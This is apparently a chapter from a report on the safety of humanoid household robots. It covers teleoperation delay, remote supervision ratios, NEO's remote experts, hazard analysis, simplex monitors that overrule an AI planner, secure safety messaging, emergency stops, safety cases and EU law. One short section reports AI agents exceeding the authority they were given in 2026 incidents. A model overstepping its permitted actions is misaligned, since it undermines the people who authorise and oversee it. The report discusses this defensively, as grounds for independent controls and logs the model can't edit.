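In one experiment, operators moved a simulated robot's hand to randomly placed targets as fast as they could, with ten trials per setting. For a 2 cm target, they needed about 13 s with no added delay, 26 s with 200 ms and 62 s with 800 ms. They overshot, waited to see where the hand had gone and moved it back. Cutting the delay below about 100 ms brought little further improvement.

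Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated mobile robot along a route. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 ms. The participants' brain activity had already changed between 100 and 200 ms, which suggests that they were working harder before their steering got worse. The paper proposes 400 ms as the longest acceptable delay, but this is a poor safety limit because performance had already declined by 300 ms.

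*ExtremControl* (2026) reports tests of a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with ten trials per task at each delay.

| Approximate total delay | Ping-pong balls returned | Time balancing a ball on the bat | Time to stack cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

The operator could stack cubes at any pace but had to return the ping-pong ball immediately. A child reaching for the android's hand is more like ping-pong, because the operator has to react quickly. The exact percentages are uncertain with ten trials, but the decline is too large to be only chance.

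The same paper estimates delays of 178 ms to more than 700 ms for ten other humanoid control set-ups, based on their published videos. These estimates are rough, and the paper was promoting a faster system. *Teleopit* (2026) reports delays of about 50 to 150 ms over Wi-Fi for another humanoid system, although its hand measurement timed the picture on a display rather than the robot's fingers. An operator in another city would usually face a longer delay.

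In simulated trials in *TEAR* (2026), longer delays mainly slowed the operator, while severe packet loss, in which many commands never arrive, also lowered the success rate. *TEAR* recommends giving the robot an onboard movement model that can take over when the connection is poor.

Sabouri reports that people find legged robots much more mentally demanding to control than wheeled ones, and that a 50 ms delay can make a robot dog miss a step on stairs. Onboard balance control gives a humanoid robot some protection against such delays.

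Letting a robot's arms yield on contact can limit the harm from a late correction. In Maniformer's door-opening test, the peak force was 120.5 N when the arm held rigidly to the commanded position and 34.6 N when it yielded. These figures come from representative movements and are not averages.

### How many robots one person can supervise

An early rule divides the time a robot can work alone by the time it needs from a person. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) credits the rule to Olsen and Wood, who found that adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit in a simulated search task.

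The rule gives much higher numbers for some newer robots. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot needed 42 s of help during 1,365 s of work with a test tube, and 21 s during 2,472 s with a disk. Dividing work time by help time gives about 33 and 118 robots per person. With ten robots, the person would be busy 31% of the time on the test tube task and 8.5% on the disk task. But nobody tested ten robots together, and the paper warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

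At 31%, two or more of the ten robots would need help at the same time almost 4% of the time, if their problems were independent. At least one robot would then be waiting for a total of about 17 minutes in an eight-hour day.

In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), 60% of attempts succeeded when one person guided four robots at once, compared with 70% when the person guided one at a time. Each condition had 40 attempts, so the difference is only four attempts and could be due to chance. The time savings were clearer, with 20 scenes taking at most 25 minutes of the person's time instead of 100. *GURU* (2026) cites military field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

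In driverless taxi services, each remote worker already supports many cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. These assistants advise cars that drive themselves, so the ratio doesn't mean that one person could control 43 humanoid robots. The ratio is also hard to judge without knowing how often the cars send requests for help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed this.

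*Introducing ROADS* (2025) studies remote operators who receive parallel requests from vehicles at roadworks. It treats as open questions how many vehicles one person can safely supervise and how many extra operators a company needs when one vehicle takes up someone's full attention.

### Regaining an accurate view

Someone who supervises many robots can't follow all of them closely. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel and Pinciroli (2019) studied this with 28 operators and eight real robots. They describe an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people perform worse because they lack engagement, awareness of the task's state and trust.

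After an alert, the supervisor has to find out which android needs help, what it is holding, who is nearby and what it was about to do. Apparently nobody has published how long this takes with an android. Assuming it takes 10 s, a person could walk 16 m and an android that executes 50 movements a second would make 500. Even a supervisor who needed 2 s would be too late to prevent a collision with someone one step away. Remote supervisors are therefore more useful for decisions that can wait, such as whether to hand over a bottle.

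A company could measure recovery time by interrupting supervisors at random, showing them live video of a kitchen, and timing how long they take to say where the child is and what the robot will do next. It could then test whether they answer sooner with a replay of the last few seconds or a written summary of the robot's plan.

### When many robots ask for help at once

The calculation for ten robots assumed that they need help independently of one another. But a faulty update, a failed web service or a blackout can make many of them request help at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars.

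In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 humanoid robots with 70 human operators, 1% of the robots need help on a normal evening, and each of those 30 gets an operator immediately. During a power cut, one in five robots, or 600, ask for help within a minute. If each request takes two minutes, the operators can handle 35 a minute, so the last robot waits about 15 minutes. The wait is longer if robots repeat unanswered requests and the system counts them as new ones.

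Operators can rank requests for help by danger, so that a robot holding a hot pan gets help before one that can't find a piece of clothing. They can also clear the queue quickly by applying one answer to many robots, but a wrong answer then causes a common-cause failure, in which all of those robots are affected by the same error.

### NEO and its remote operators

NEO is a 30-kilogram household humanoid from the American company 1X. The company's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as autonomous by default. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a session for a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely. The owner can also steer it from anywhere with a phone and a VR headset. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reports that 1X planned to deliver the robot by December 2026 but had not specified which functions would work without human help.

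Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at about the eye level of an adult. The expert also hears what the robot hears, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The expert can connect only after the owner schedules a session and then admits them by voice or phone. Light rings at the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected.

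The owner also chooses which tasks the expert may do. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's chief executive said NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. This limit prevents many of the worst kitchen accidents, provided the robot recognises such objects or the expert obeys the rule.

Under this arrangement, the expert's role is more to supply skills NEO lacks than to supervise its safety. 1X doesn't mention any employee watching NEO when it works autonomously, though the owner can monitor it through an app. Human control doesn't guarantee smooth movement either. In an early press demonstration that Smartmania describes, a person controlled everything NEO did, yet the robot took two minutes to fold one piece of clothing and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

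Delay matters here because NEO's hands can move at up to 8 m/s, according to 1X. Even at 1 m/s, a hand travels 20 cm during a 200 ms delay. Fatigue may matter too, since the experts wear VR headsets. In Maniformer's tests, people reported discomfort after an average of about 19 minutes in VR, compared with 62 minutes at an ordinary screen. The VR average excludes two sessions that ended after 3 and 8 minutes, and including them lowers it to about 16 minutes. There were only nine sessions per device, but long chores may require breaks or a change of operator.

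1X also uses the sessions to train NEO, so the robot may learn an operator's unnecessary movements. In Maniformer's experiments, a model kept about 90% of the extra distance that such movements added to demonstrations.

### What the owner consents to

Letting an employee see the home during a session is different from letting 1X use the recordings for training. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that the first buyers must agree to let employees see inside their homes through the robot. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X as saying that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. The two reports are compatible, because an expert has to see the kitchen to work in it even if 1X doesn't train on the recording.

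Buyers learn little about either arrangement from the documents they accept with a pre-order. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require them to consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which mainly covers websites, payments, marketing and job applications and doesn't mention the robot's cameras or expert sessions. A separate agreement may cover these before delivery. An owner's consent doesn't mean that a visitor or a neighbour's child has agreed to let an employee watch them.

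1X promises to blur people in the picture the expert sees and lets owners mark rooms that NEO may not enter. Smartmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide letters on the table, and that NEO can't clean a bathroom if the owner has marked it off-limits. Blurring could also make it harder for the expert to see what a child is reaching for, so a safety test of NEO should include sessions with blurring switched on.

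### AI agents that exceed their authority

An AI model that directs an android needs limits much like those on a human expert, including a list of permitted tasks and forbidden rooms. In several incidents in 2026, cloud-based AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, exceeded what people had authorised. These incidents imply that telling a model to stay within its task doesn't reliably keep it there. They strengthen the case for controlling locks and payments with separate software. Supervisors also need records that the model can't edit. But the incidents did not involve robots, so they don't show how often a model would exceed its authority while directing an android, or whether anyone would get hurt. They are most relevant to models with access to accounts, the web and connected devices, because a model that can only choose from a short list of approved movements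 has fewer ways to go beyond its task.

### Investigating a decision after an accident

Driverless cars are again the closest comparison. All seven companies that replied to US Senator Edward Markey claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Markey's office (2026) reports that a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

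To test the claim in a particular accident, an investigator has to work through four questions:

1. What did the car ask, and what picture did it send?
2. What did the remote assistant answer, and when did the answer arrive?
3. Did the car's own sensors show that following the advice would be dangerous?
4. Did the car check the advice against those sensors before it moved?

If the sensors detected no danger, the car had no data to justify rejecting the assistant's advice. If they did detect danger and the car moved anyway, its safeguard failed or did not exist. The assistant may have made the same mistake in both cases, but the company would have to fix different things.

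Senator Markey's office also argues that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver. By the same reasoning, an android alone with a family needs stricter safeguards than one beside a trained handler.

Investigators would need records from more parties if an android had a remote planner. If a child fell ill after eating the hazelnut biscuits, they would want the following records. The last column gives only the likely holders because contracts differ.

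| Record | Question it helps answer | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images, sound and joint positions | Which packet did the android pick up? | Robot or its maker |
| Spoken request and permissions | Did the parent mention the allergy? | Robot maker or owner's app |
| Model version, standing instructions, input and output | What did the planner receive and return? | Model provider or robot maker |
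| Search results and a copy of the page | Did the page list hazelnuts at that moment? | Search service or website, perhaps nobody |
| Times of sending and arrival | Did a correction arrive too late? | Robot, cloud host and network provider |
| Operator's picture and commands | What did the remote person see and approve? | Operator's employer |

Investigators can combine these records only if the clocks are synchronized. If the operator's clock is 0.5 s behind the robot's, a stop command sent 0.3 s after a collision will appear to come before it.

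Privacy limits how much an android should keep. It could overwrite its video every ten minutes and save it only after a fall, a hard contact or a complaint. That would preserve video of a collision, but if the child fell ill half an hour later, the video of the biscuits might be gone. The android could keep the request, the plan and the retrieved page for longer, since they take up little space and reveal less than continuous video.

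### Why a rerun may give another result

Investigators might rerun the planner with the same images and request to see whether it repeats the mistake. By then, the website may have corrected the page, the search service may rank another page first, or the provider may have replaced the model. Many models' outputs are also partly random, so a correct rerun doesn't rule out the model as the cause. If the original mistake occurs in 5% of runs, 20 reruns will all give the right answer about 36% of the time.

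A better test would run the original model many times with a saved copy of the original page, then repeat the runs with only the page changed. If the mistakes disappear, the page contributed to them. If they continue, investigators can look at the images, the request or the model. The provider would need to keep old versions of the model available after it stops selling them. Without the old version, investigators can still use saved inputs and outputs to establish what the planner did, but not how likely it was to do it again.

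## Engineering standards and safety cases

A maker has to show that its humanoid robot is safe enough before selling it. Most makers do this using engineering standards and a test laboratory such as TÜV Rheinland or SGS. Engineers wrote most robot standards for machines that stay upright when the power is cut, and few of those machines received their plans from a remote server.

### What an assessor examines

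The assessment of a new robot usually has five steps:

1. The maker describes what the robot is for, where it will work, who will be nearby and how people might misuse it.
2. The maker lists the hazards, such as crushing, electric shock and falls, and estimates the risk of each.
3. The maker removes each hazard if possible, otherwise adds a safeguard, and warns users about any risk that remains.
4. If a safeguard depends on electronics or software, the maker calculates how often it could fail.
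5. The laboratory checks the documents, tests the robot and issues a certificate for that model and use.

ISO 12100 describes the first three steps for machines in general, and ISO 13849 covers the fourth. ISO 13849 has five performance levels, from a to e. At level d, the chance that a safeguard fails dangerously is between one in 10 million and one in a million per hour, and at level e it is ten times lower.

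The required level depends on how serious an injury could be, how often people are within reach and whether they can get out of the way. If a robot could seriously injure people who are often near it, it needs level d when they can usually step aside and level e when they can't. A toddler probably can't step away from an android the way an adult can step away from a slow robot arm.

Digit, a warehouse humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, has a separate safety computer that meets level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. In a fleet of 10,000 androids in constant use, a level d safeguard would fail dangerously on one of them every 100 to 1,000 hours. The failure would hurt someone only if the android needed the safeguard before anyone repaired the fault.

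These calculations suit parts that wear out. An AI model instead tends to repeat a mistake in similar scenes, so its failure rate depends on how often those scenes occur in a home. A laboratory can't calculate that frequency from the hardware.

### The standards and their gaps

| Standard | Scope | Status in late 2026 | Networks and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their applications | Revised edition published in 2025 | Has cybersecurity requirements, but no separate method for approving AI models |
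| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; the revision extends to other service robots | 2014 edition and a revision project | Treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard; the 2014 edition has little on network attacks |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that need active control to stay upright | Committee draft | The public summary mentions neither |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots | Published | Mainly concerns electrical, fire and mechanical hazards |
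| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Published in several parts | Covers networks in detail, but not whether an AI model decides well |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 | AI in safety-related systems | TR 5469 published in 2024 as guidance; TS 22440 is the project for requirements | Covers AI directly |

TR 5469 sorts AI models by how well existing safety methods apply to them. Engineers can check some models the way they check ordinary software, and can make others acceptable with extra measures. No sufficient method exists for the rest. A large remote planner probably belongs in this last group, which is a good reason not to give it a safety function.

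According to BSI, the British standards body, robots that balance actively needed their own standard because ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industry. Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in May 2025. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and hope to publish it in about May 2028.

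Even when finished, the standard won't cover a humanoid in a home, because ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, so it would not cover a humanoid that a remote worker steers all the time. A second part will deal with how companies install the robots it covers.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE. The group found that engineers mainly lack an agreed way to classify humanoids, tests of their stability, and guidance on how they should interact with people. For home assistants, the group recommends strengthening ISO 13482 and creating a UL certification for consumers.

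The group lists privacy, cybersecurity, overreliance and cluttered rooms as the main risks of general home assistants, but not physical injury. This is hard to reconcile with its market chapter, where it gives the average humanoid's weight as 66 kg and warns that a falling one could trap a toddler or an elderly person. A home certification based on that list would miss physical injury, one of the most obvious dangers.

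Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity or standards. A committee setting limits for remote planners therefore has less evidence than one setting limits for collisions.

China has presented a national standards system for humanoids that covers AI more directly. According to China Media Group, it has six parts, including one for safety and ethics, and its computing rules cover how developers handle data and train and deploy models. Those are the right topics for a connected humanoid, but how strict the system is will depend on the detailed test requirements.

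### What existing certificates cover

In one of the best-known approvals of a working humanoid, a laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, approved Digit on one customer's production line. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* explains that such field audits look for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards on site. The approval doesn't automatically carry over to another warehouse, which could have different shelves, floors and routes.

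The company also says it built Digit to comply with six standards, including ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 (Agility Robotics' *beyond the hype*, a product page). This is a weaker claim than saying that Digit is certified to them.

Digit also shows why a safeguard on the robot may not be enough. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes adding the safety computer, a controlled stop for lost communication and a hand-held control for staff. The company concluded that these measures were "still not enough to guarantee the safety of people" and kept people and its deployed robots apart.

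Agility Robotics announced Digit 5 in 2026 and means it to work without fences. The robot weighs 129 kg, nearly twice the average in the IEEE group's data. Early customers should get it in the first half of 2027, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* quotes Agility's technology chief as saying that the robot's onboard computer is part of a safety case the company is still building. Apparently no maker has published a complete safety case for a humanoid.

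TÜV Rheinland has certified other humanoids for sale in Europe. The AGIBOT A3 Ultra received a radio approval and certificates for electrical, mechanical and functional safety (China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026)). Functional safety concerns safeguards run by electronics or software. To judge that certificate, a buyer would need to know which safeguards it covers and at what performance level.

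The Mornine humanoid from AiMOGA, a company linked to the Chinese carmaker Chery, has certificates for machinery safety, radio equipment and EN 18031, a European security standard for radio devices. AiMOGA claims Mornine is the first humanoid with all three, according to JPNN's *Pertama di Dunia, Robot Humanoid Mornine Kantongi 3 Sertifikasi Standar Uni Eropa*. EN 18031 is relevant to attempts by strangers to take over the robot. Neither that standard nor a radio test would detect errors by the robot's planner, such as serving a child the wrong biscuits.

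Certificates for fixed robot arms fill some of the gaps, though these arms, unlike humanoids, don't have to keep their balance. Mantis Robotics (2026) has an arm that works without a fence at up to 10 m/s, with 47 safety functions certified at level d. SGS checked another arm, from the Chinese company DOBOT, against the cybersecurity requirements of ISO 10218, including login controls and secure updates. Techman Robot (2026) announced that a third arm met level 2 of an IEC 62443 standard, which means protection against deliberate attacks by people with simple tools and ordinary skills.

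### A hazard analysis that includes the cloud and the operator

An ordinary hazard analysis asks what happens when a part breaks. A connected android can also injure someone while every part works as designed, for example when a correct command arrives late. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, therefore looks for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. For an android that hands someone a mug of hot tea, it works as follows:

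1. The team names the harm it wants to prevent, here a scald, and the situation that leads to it.
2. It draws a diagram of who can command whom and what each can see. The diagram includes the owner, the remote operator, the planner, the cloud host and the company that supplies the model.
3. For each command, it asks what happens if the command is missing, comes in the wrong situation, comes at the wrong time or lasts too short or too long.
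4. It looks for causes, such as a delay, a misleading picture or a misunderstanding between two people.
5. It writes a requirement for each cause and decides who has to meet it.

The third and fourth steps give these results for the command "open the hand":

| Problem | Result | Possible cause outside the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Command is missing | The person pulls, the hand stays closed and the tea spills | The link fails during the handover |
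| Wrong situation | The hand opens when nobody holds the mug | Privacy blurring hides the person's hand from the operator |
| Wrong time | The hand opens after the person has let go again | The server responds slowly |
| Wrong duration | The hand opens halfway and the mug tips | The next action chunk arrives late |

An onboard rule prevents the second and third problems by letting the hand open only while a wrist sensor detects that someone else is carrying the mug's weight. For the other two, the android needs an onboard program that can finish or cancel a handover without the server.

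The same questions apply to the model supplier's command to install a new model. The command is dangerous if it takes effect while the android is holding the tea, or before anyone has tested the new model on that robot. An analysis limited to the robot's parts would miss these hazards because the supplier isn't one of those parts.

STPA doesn't give probabilities, and nobody can prove that a team has found every dangerous command. Incidents can reveal commands that a team overlooked. Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework* describes a robot that became highly unstable because its programmers had told it to keep its balance at any cost. The command was reasonable but became dangerous in a situation they hadn't foreseen.

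### A simple controller that can overrule the AI model

A designer who can't prove that a large model always acts safely can put a much simpler controller between the model and the motors. Engineers call this a simplex architecture. It repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The AI model proposes the next movement.
2. An onboard monitor calculates where the robot would end up if it made that movement and then stopped.
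3. If it could still stop within its limits, the monitor lets the movement through.
4. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over and stops the robot.
5. The model gets control back only when conditions that the designer has set are met.

Before accepting a movement proposed by the AI model, the monitor has to check whether the robot could still stop afterwards, because a check of its present position may come too late. If the robot starts in a state from which it can stop, and every accepted movement leads to another such state, it can always stop. This holds whatever the AI model proposes, provided the sensors and the backup controller work.

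Suppose the monitor has to keep an android's hand away from a hot stove. The hand moves at speed v, the monitor checks it every T seconds and the arm brakes at rate a. The monitor has to intervene at the latest at this distance:

d = v × T + v² / (2a)

At 1 m/s, with a check every 0.02 s and braking at 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 12 cm. At 0.5 m/s, it is 3.5 cm, so a slower hand can work much closer to the stove.

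An assessor can examine the monitor and the backup controller line by line, which nobody can do with a model that has billions of parameters. Agility Robotics uses the safety computer in its Digit robot in much the same way. It intervenes if the main computer has a software fault or makes a bad decision.

The method is harder to apply to a humanoid than to a robot arm, because the backup controller has to keep the robot upright as well as brake. The monitor also depends on its sensors. Mantis uses range sensors that detect anything moving near its arm, without having to identify it. Digit 5 combines AI with vision-based sensors to find people, according to TecnoAndroid. Its separate safety controller may be simple, but an assessor also has to know how often the vision system fails to detect someone.

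Like other simple onboard safeguards, the monitor gives little protection against semantic hazards.

### Safety messages over an untrusted network

Sometimes the monitor or the stop button is outside the robot, so its messages have to cross a network. Engineers don't try to prove that every router and radio works. They assume that the network may damage, lose, repeat or delay any message, and design the two ends to notice:

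1. The sender adds a sequence number to each message, along with the identity of the sender and the intended robot.
2. It calculates a checksum, a number that depends on everything in the message, and adds that too.
3. The robot recalculates the checksum and checks the number and the identities.
4. If everything is right, it restarts a timer and sends back the sequence number.
5. If the timer runs out, the robot goes to its safe state without waiting for a command.

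| Network fault | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Damaged message | Checksum |
| Lost, repeated or reordered message | Sequence number |
| Message for another robot | Identity |
| Broken connection | Timer |
| Steady delay | The returned sequence number comes back late |

The last row needs its own check. If the network delays every message by two seconds, the messages still arrive regularly and in the right order, so the robot's timer never runs out. The sender detects the delay when its own number takes too long to come back. It can then make the robot stop by no longer sending valid messages, but up to two seconds of messages may already be on their way. Including the latest number received from the robot in each message avoids that wait, because the robot can then reject old messages itself.

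A 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4.3 billion randomly damaged messages. If a controller sent 50 messages a second and the network damaged one in 1,000, the robot would accept a damaged message about once every 2,700 years. Digit uses a protocol of this general type, FailSafe over EtherCAT, for communication between devices.

A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, who can change a message and calculate a new checksum for it. To guard against this, the sender also has to add a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. The keys must differ between robots, but the Unitree humanoids that security researchers examined shared keys.

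The timer's length is a trade-off between late stops and unnecessary ones. If a controller sends a message every 20 milliseconds and the network loses 1% of them at random, a robot that stops after three missing messages in a row makes about 1.4 unnecessary stops in an eight-hour day. A robot that stops after five makes about one in 19 years of daily use at the same hours. Waiting for the two extra messages delays the stop by 40 milliseconds, in which a person walks about 6 cm.

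At the 3.6% failure rate from the simulated G1 stops, the shorter timer would make a humanoid robot fall about every 20 working days. The longer timer looks clearly better, but radio networks often lose many messages in a row, and a one-second gap would trigger either timer. A second transmitter on another frequency would therefore help more than a longer wait.

### Wireless emergency stops for a robot on two legs

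A safe wireless emergency stop keeps sending a message that allows the robot to run. The robot stops when the messages end, whether because someone has pressed the button, its battery is flat or the person carrying it has walked out of range. In the Siemens factory cell, for example, the G1 stopped after 0.192 s of radio silence. If the button sent a signal only when pressed, nobody would notice a flat battery until the robot failed to stop.

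A stop button in a phone app that works only through the maker's cloud can't replace such a button. In a home, the button also has to be within reach. An android that works in several rooms could have one button on its back, where someone can press it without reaching past the arms, and another that the owner carries.

Under the usual rules, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, which means that it ends with the power off. An android that stands still with its motors running has made only a category 2 stop. To complete an emergency stop without falling, it would have to:

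1. stop its hands and finish the current step, so that both feet are on the ground;
2. keep hold of any object, but release a person it has gripped;
3. sit or kneel;
4. cut the power to its motors;
5. stay off until someone in the room has checked it and resets it.

This takes longer than stopping an arm, and the person may have pressed the button because the android's arm was pressing against a child. A designer could cut power to the arms immediately and keep the legs running. Limp arms would relieve the pressure but could drop a pan or upset the robot's balance. Simulations can't determine which design is better, so a maker would have to measure contact forces on a test dummy for both.

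Digit 5 offers a partial model because it can sit down when someone comes very close. But a 129 kg robot could cause an injury by sitting on a foot or a small pet, so it needs a clear view of the floor behind it.

Buyers have no simple way to compare how humanoid robots behave when someone turns them off. Prather and Keller suggest including this behavior in a classification of robots. Another scale in their report separates robots that stay stable without power from those that need active control to balance. A label based on these two features would warn a family that turning off the robot could make it fall.

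### A short safety case for a home android

A certificate usually covers one aspect of a robot, such as its radio or its electrical safety. A safety case is supposed to connect all the evidence to a single claim. For an android with a remote planner, the top claim might be:

In a flat without stairs, this android, with the stated hardware and software versions, causes less than one serious injury per million operating hours while it tidies up, carries cold food and opens doors.

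The limit is an assumption. It would still allow about 88 serious injuries a year among 10,000 androids in constant use, so society as well as engineers should judge whether it is acceptable. The stated use matters as much as the limit, because the same evidence might not support a claim about hot drinks or stairs.

The maker can't support this claim just by trying out the robot. By the rule of three, the maker would need 3 million hours without a serious injury, which would take 100 robots in constant use more than three years. The software would change many times in those years. The maker therefore has to divide the claim into parts that it can test separately.

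| Sub-claim | Evidence available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link: the android ends any movement safely without the server | A real G1 reached a stable stand in 12 of 12 disconnections | No published test of a humanoid that loses a remote movement model while carrying something |
| Wrong plan: the android almost never carries out a dangerous plan | Tests of hazard recognition and of planted notes | No error rate for ordinary work in homes |
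| Hostile command: nobody without permission can control the android | Security examinations and certificates | New flaws can appear after the test |
| Changed model: no new model goes into use before it passes the tests for the other claims | Signed updates and staged releases | Rare hazards and backdoors can pass the tests |

The first sub-claim is the easiest to improve. A laboratory can disconnect an android thousands of times, with different loads and in different postures, and count the falls. About 3,000 disconnections without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 1,000.

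Surve and colleagues compare 39 known kinds of attack with 35 defences, which gives makers a useful checklist for hostile commands. The maker could name a defence for each attack that applies to its android and have an independent team test those defences. It would still need a way to receive reports of flaws and repair them after the sale.

IEC 62443 adds a way to limit the damage by dividing a network into zones and controlling the connections between them. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC CTU, applies this to the Unitree G1. It recommends a separate zone without direct internet access, where a firewall blocks all but approved connections. In this design, approved traffic passes through a guarded relay, the AI models run on a nearby computer, and a separate server keeps logs.

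That arrangement suits a factory better than a home. Few families have someone who could maintain it, and it would rule out a planner in a distant data centre unless the family approved an exception. The institute also considers running the G1 entirely offline, which protects the data best but loses many functions. Changing the robot's software to stop its telemetry is difficult because another program automatically restarts the telemetry processes.

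The wrong plan is the weakest part of this safety case. Suppose an android hands over ten objects a day, one handover in 100 would be dangerous, and the planner fails to detect one in 100 of those. One android would then make a dangerous handover about every three years, but a fleet of 10,000 would make about ten a day. Most might not cause an injury, for example because an adult steps in, but the maker can't simply assume that.

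To show that the planner overlooks fewer than one danger in 10,000, the maker would need to test it on about 30,000 different dangerous scenes without a mistake. The scenes would have to resemble what happens in real homes, including dangers that nobody mentions in the request. If the testers forgot about nut allergies, even 30,000 correct answers would be no evidence that the planner recognises when biscuits are dangerous to someone with a nut allergy.

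The maker can also make the claim easier to support by restricting what the android may do. If it can't pick up medicines, cleaning products or knives, a planning mistake can hurt someone in fewer ways. But the onboard software must then recognise these objects reliably, so the restriction only narrows the gap.

The four sub-claims also depend on one another. An attacker with full control of the onboard computer could disable the response to a lost link, and a new model could make planning mistakes that the old one didn't. Calculating the overall risk as if the four failures were independent would therefore be wrong.

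### Whether approval can outlast an update

After a model update, some of the evidence in a humanoid robot's safety case is about a model the robot no longer runs. Standards change far more slowly than models. According to ZDNet Korea, ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, while Google released several versions of its robot models between 2025 and late 2026. A standard can't approve each version, but it can specify which tests a maker has to repeat after an update.

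A maker can avoid the problem for a time by freezing the approved version. The evidence remains valid, but the version's mistakes and security flaws remain unfixed. If the planner runs on another company's servers, the approval ends in practice when that company switches off the old version. The maker's contract with that company should therefore state how long the version will remain available and forbid unannounced changes.

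Freezing only the safety software is a better compromise. If the monitor, the backup controller and the emergency stop run on a separate computer, a new planner can't alter them. The maker can then keep much of the evidence about contact hazards, unless the new planner makes the robot adopt postures or reach speeds that the tests didn't include.

SGS's checks on the DOBOT arm covered secure software updates. Such a check can show that a robot accepts only genuine updates, but not that the new software behaves safely, so an authorised update with a dangerous model would pass.

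An assessor could approve limits on a robot's actions instead of the model that plans them, so that any planner may give commands within those limits. If an android may carry only soft objects weighing less than 1 kg, at low speed, a new planner would hardly change the risk of a crushed hand. But the android could still serve biscuits within those limits, and a new planner might be worse at noticing an allergy, so the maker would still have to repeat the planning tests.

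Repeating the tests needn't take long if the scenes are recorded. At 5 s per scene, 30,000 scenes take about 42 hours on one computer. Some scenes should remain secret, because a developer could otherwise train the model to pass them. The maker would also have to repeat some tests on a real humanoid robot, since a plan that looks safe in text may be awkward to carry out.

No company can keep the live web from changing, and an approved copy would soon lack the latest recall notices. An assessor can instead test how the robot responds to wrong, outdated and hostile pages. The approval then covers how the robot uses sources, so it doesn't automatically lapse when a web page changes. This works only if the test pages resemble those the robot will find later, so the maker has to add new ones as attacks and websites change.

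Monitoring after release can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. Control Engineering proposes testing a robot's interaction with the physical world before release and during use, then using the results in the design and in a simulation of the robot. The proposal doesn't yet have fixed pass marks, and Control Engineering expects companies to begin with rough ratings. These ratings will be of limited use for approval until someone decides which results would require stopping the fleet.

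The maker could also run the same 200 test scenes every night to detect an unannounced change in a remote model. If the usual error rate is 1%, it should see about two mistakes a night. A rise to 5% would produce about ten, which is easy to notice, but a rise to 2% would produce about four, which could easily be chance. The maker could combine the results of several nights if it used different scenes each time, but a small increase in errors might still go unnoticed for a week or more.

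## Laws and government restrictions

Engineering standards are usually voluntary, but a maker must obey the law wherever it sells its humanoid robot. In the European Union, several product laws apply to the same robot. The United States restricts new foreign-made models and otherwise relies on general product-safety law. China combines humanoid standards with binding rules on data and security flaws.

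### The European machinery rules

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's main law on robot safety is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive, but robots that makers placed on the market under the directive can stay on sale.

It is unclear whether the regulation covers home androids. It excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and an android with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. A robot vacuum is a household appliance, but an android that cooks, opens doors and also works in hotels is harder to classify. If it counts as an appliance, its maker has to meet the radio rules instead, which cover electrical safety and network security but contain little about autonomous movement. The maker of the Mornine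 humanoid took the cautious approach and obtained both machinery and radio certificates.

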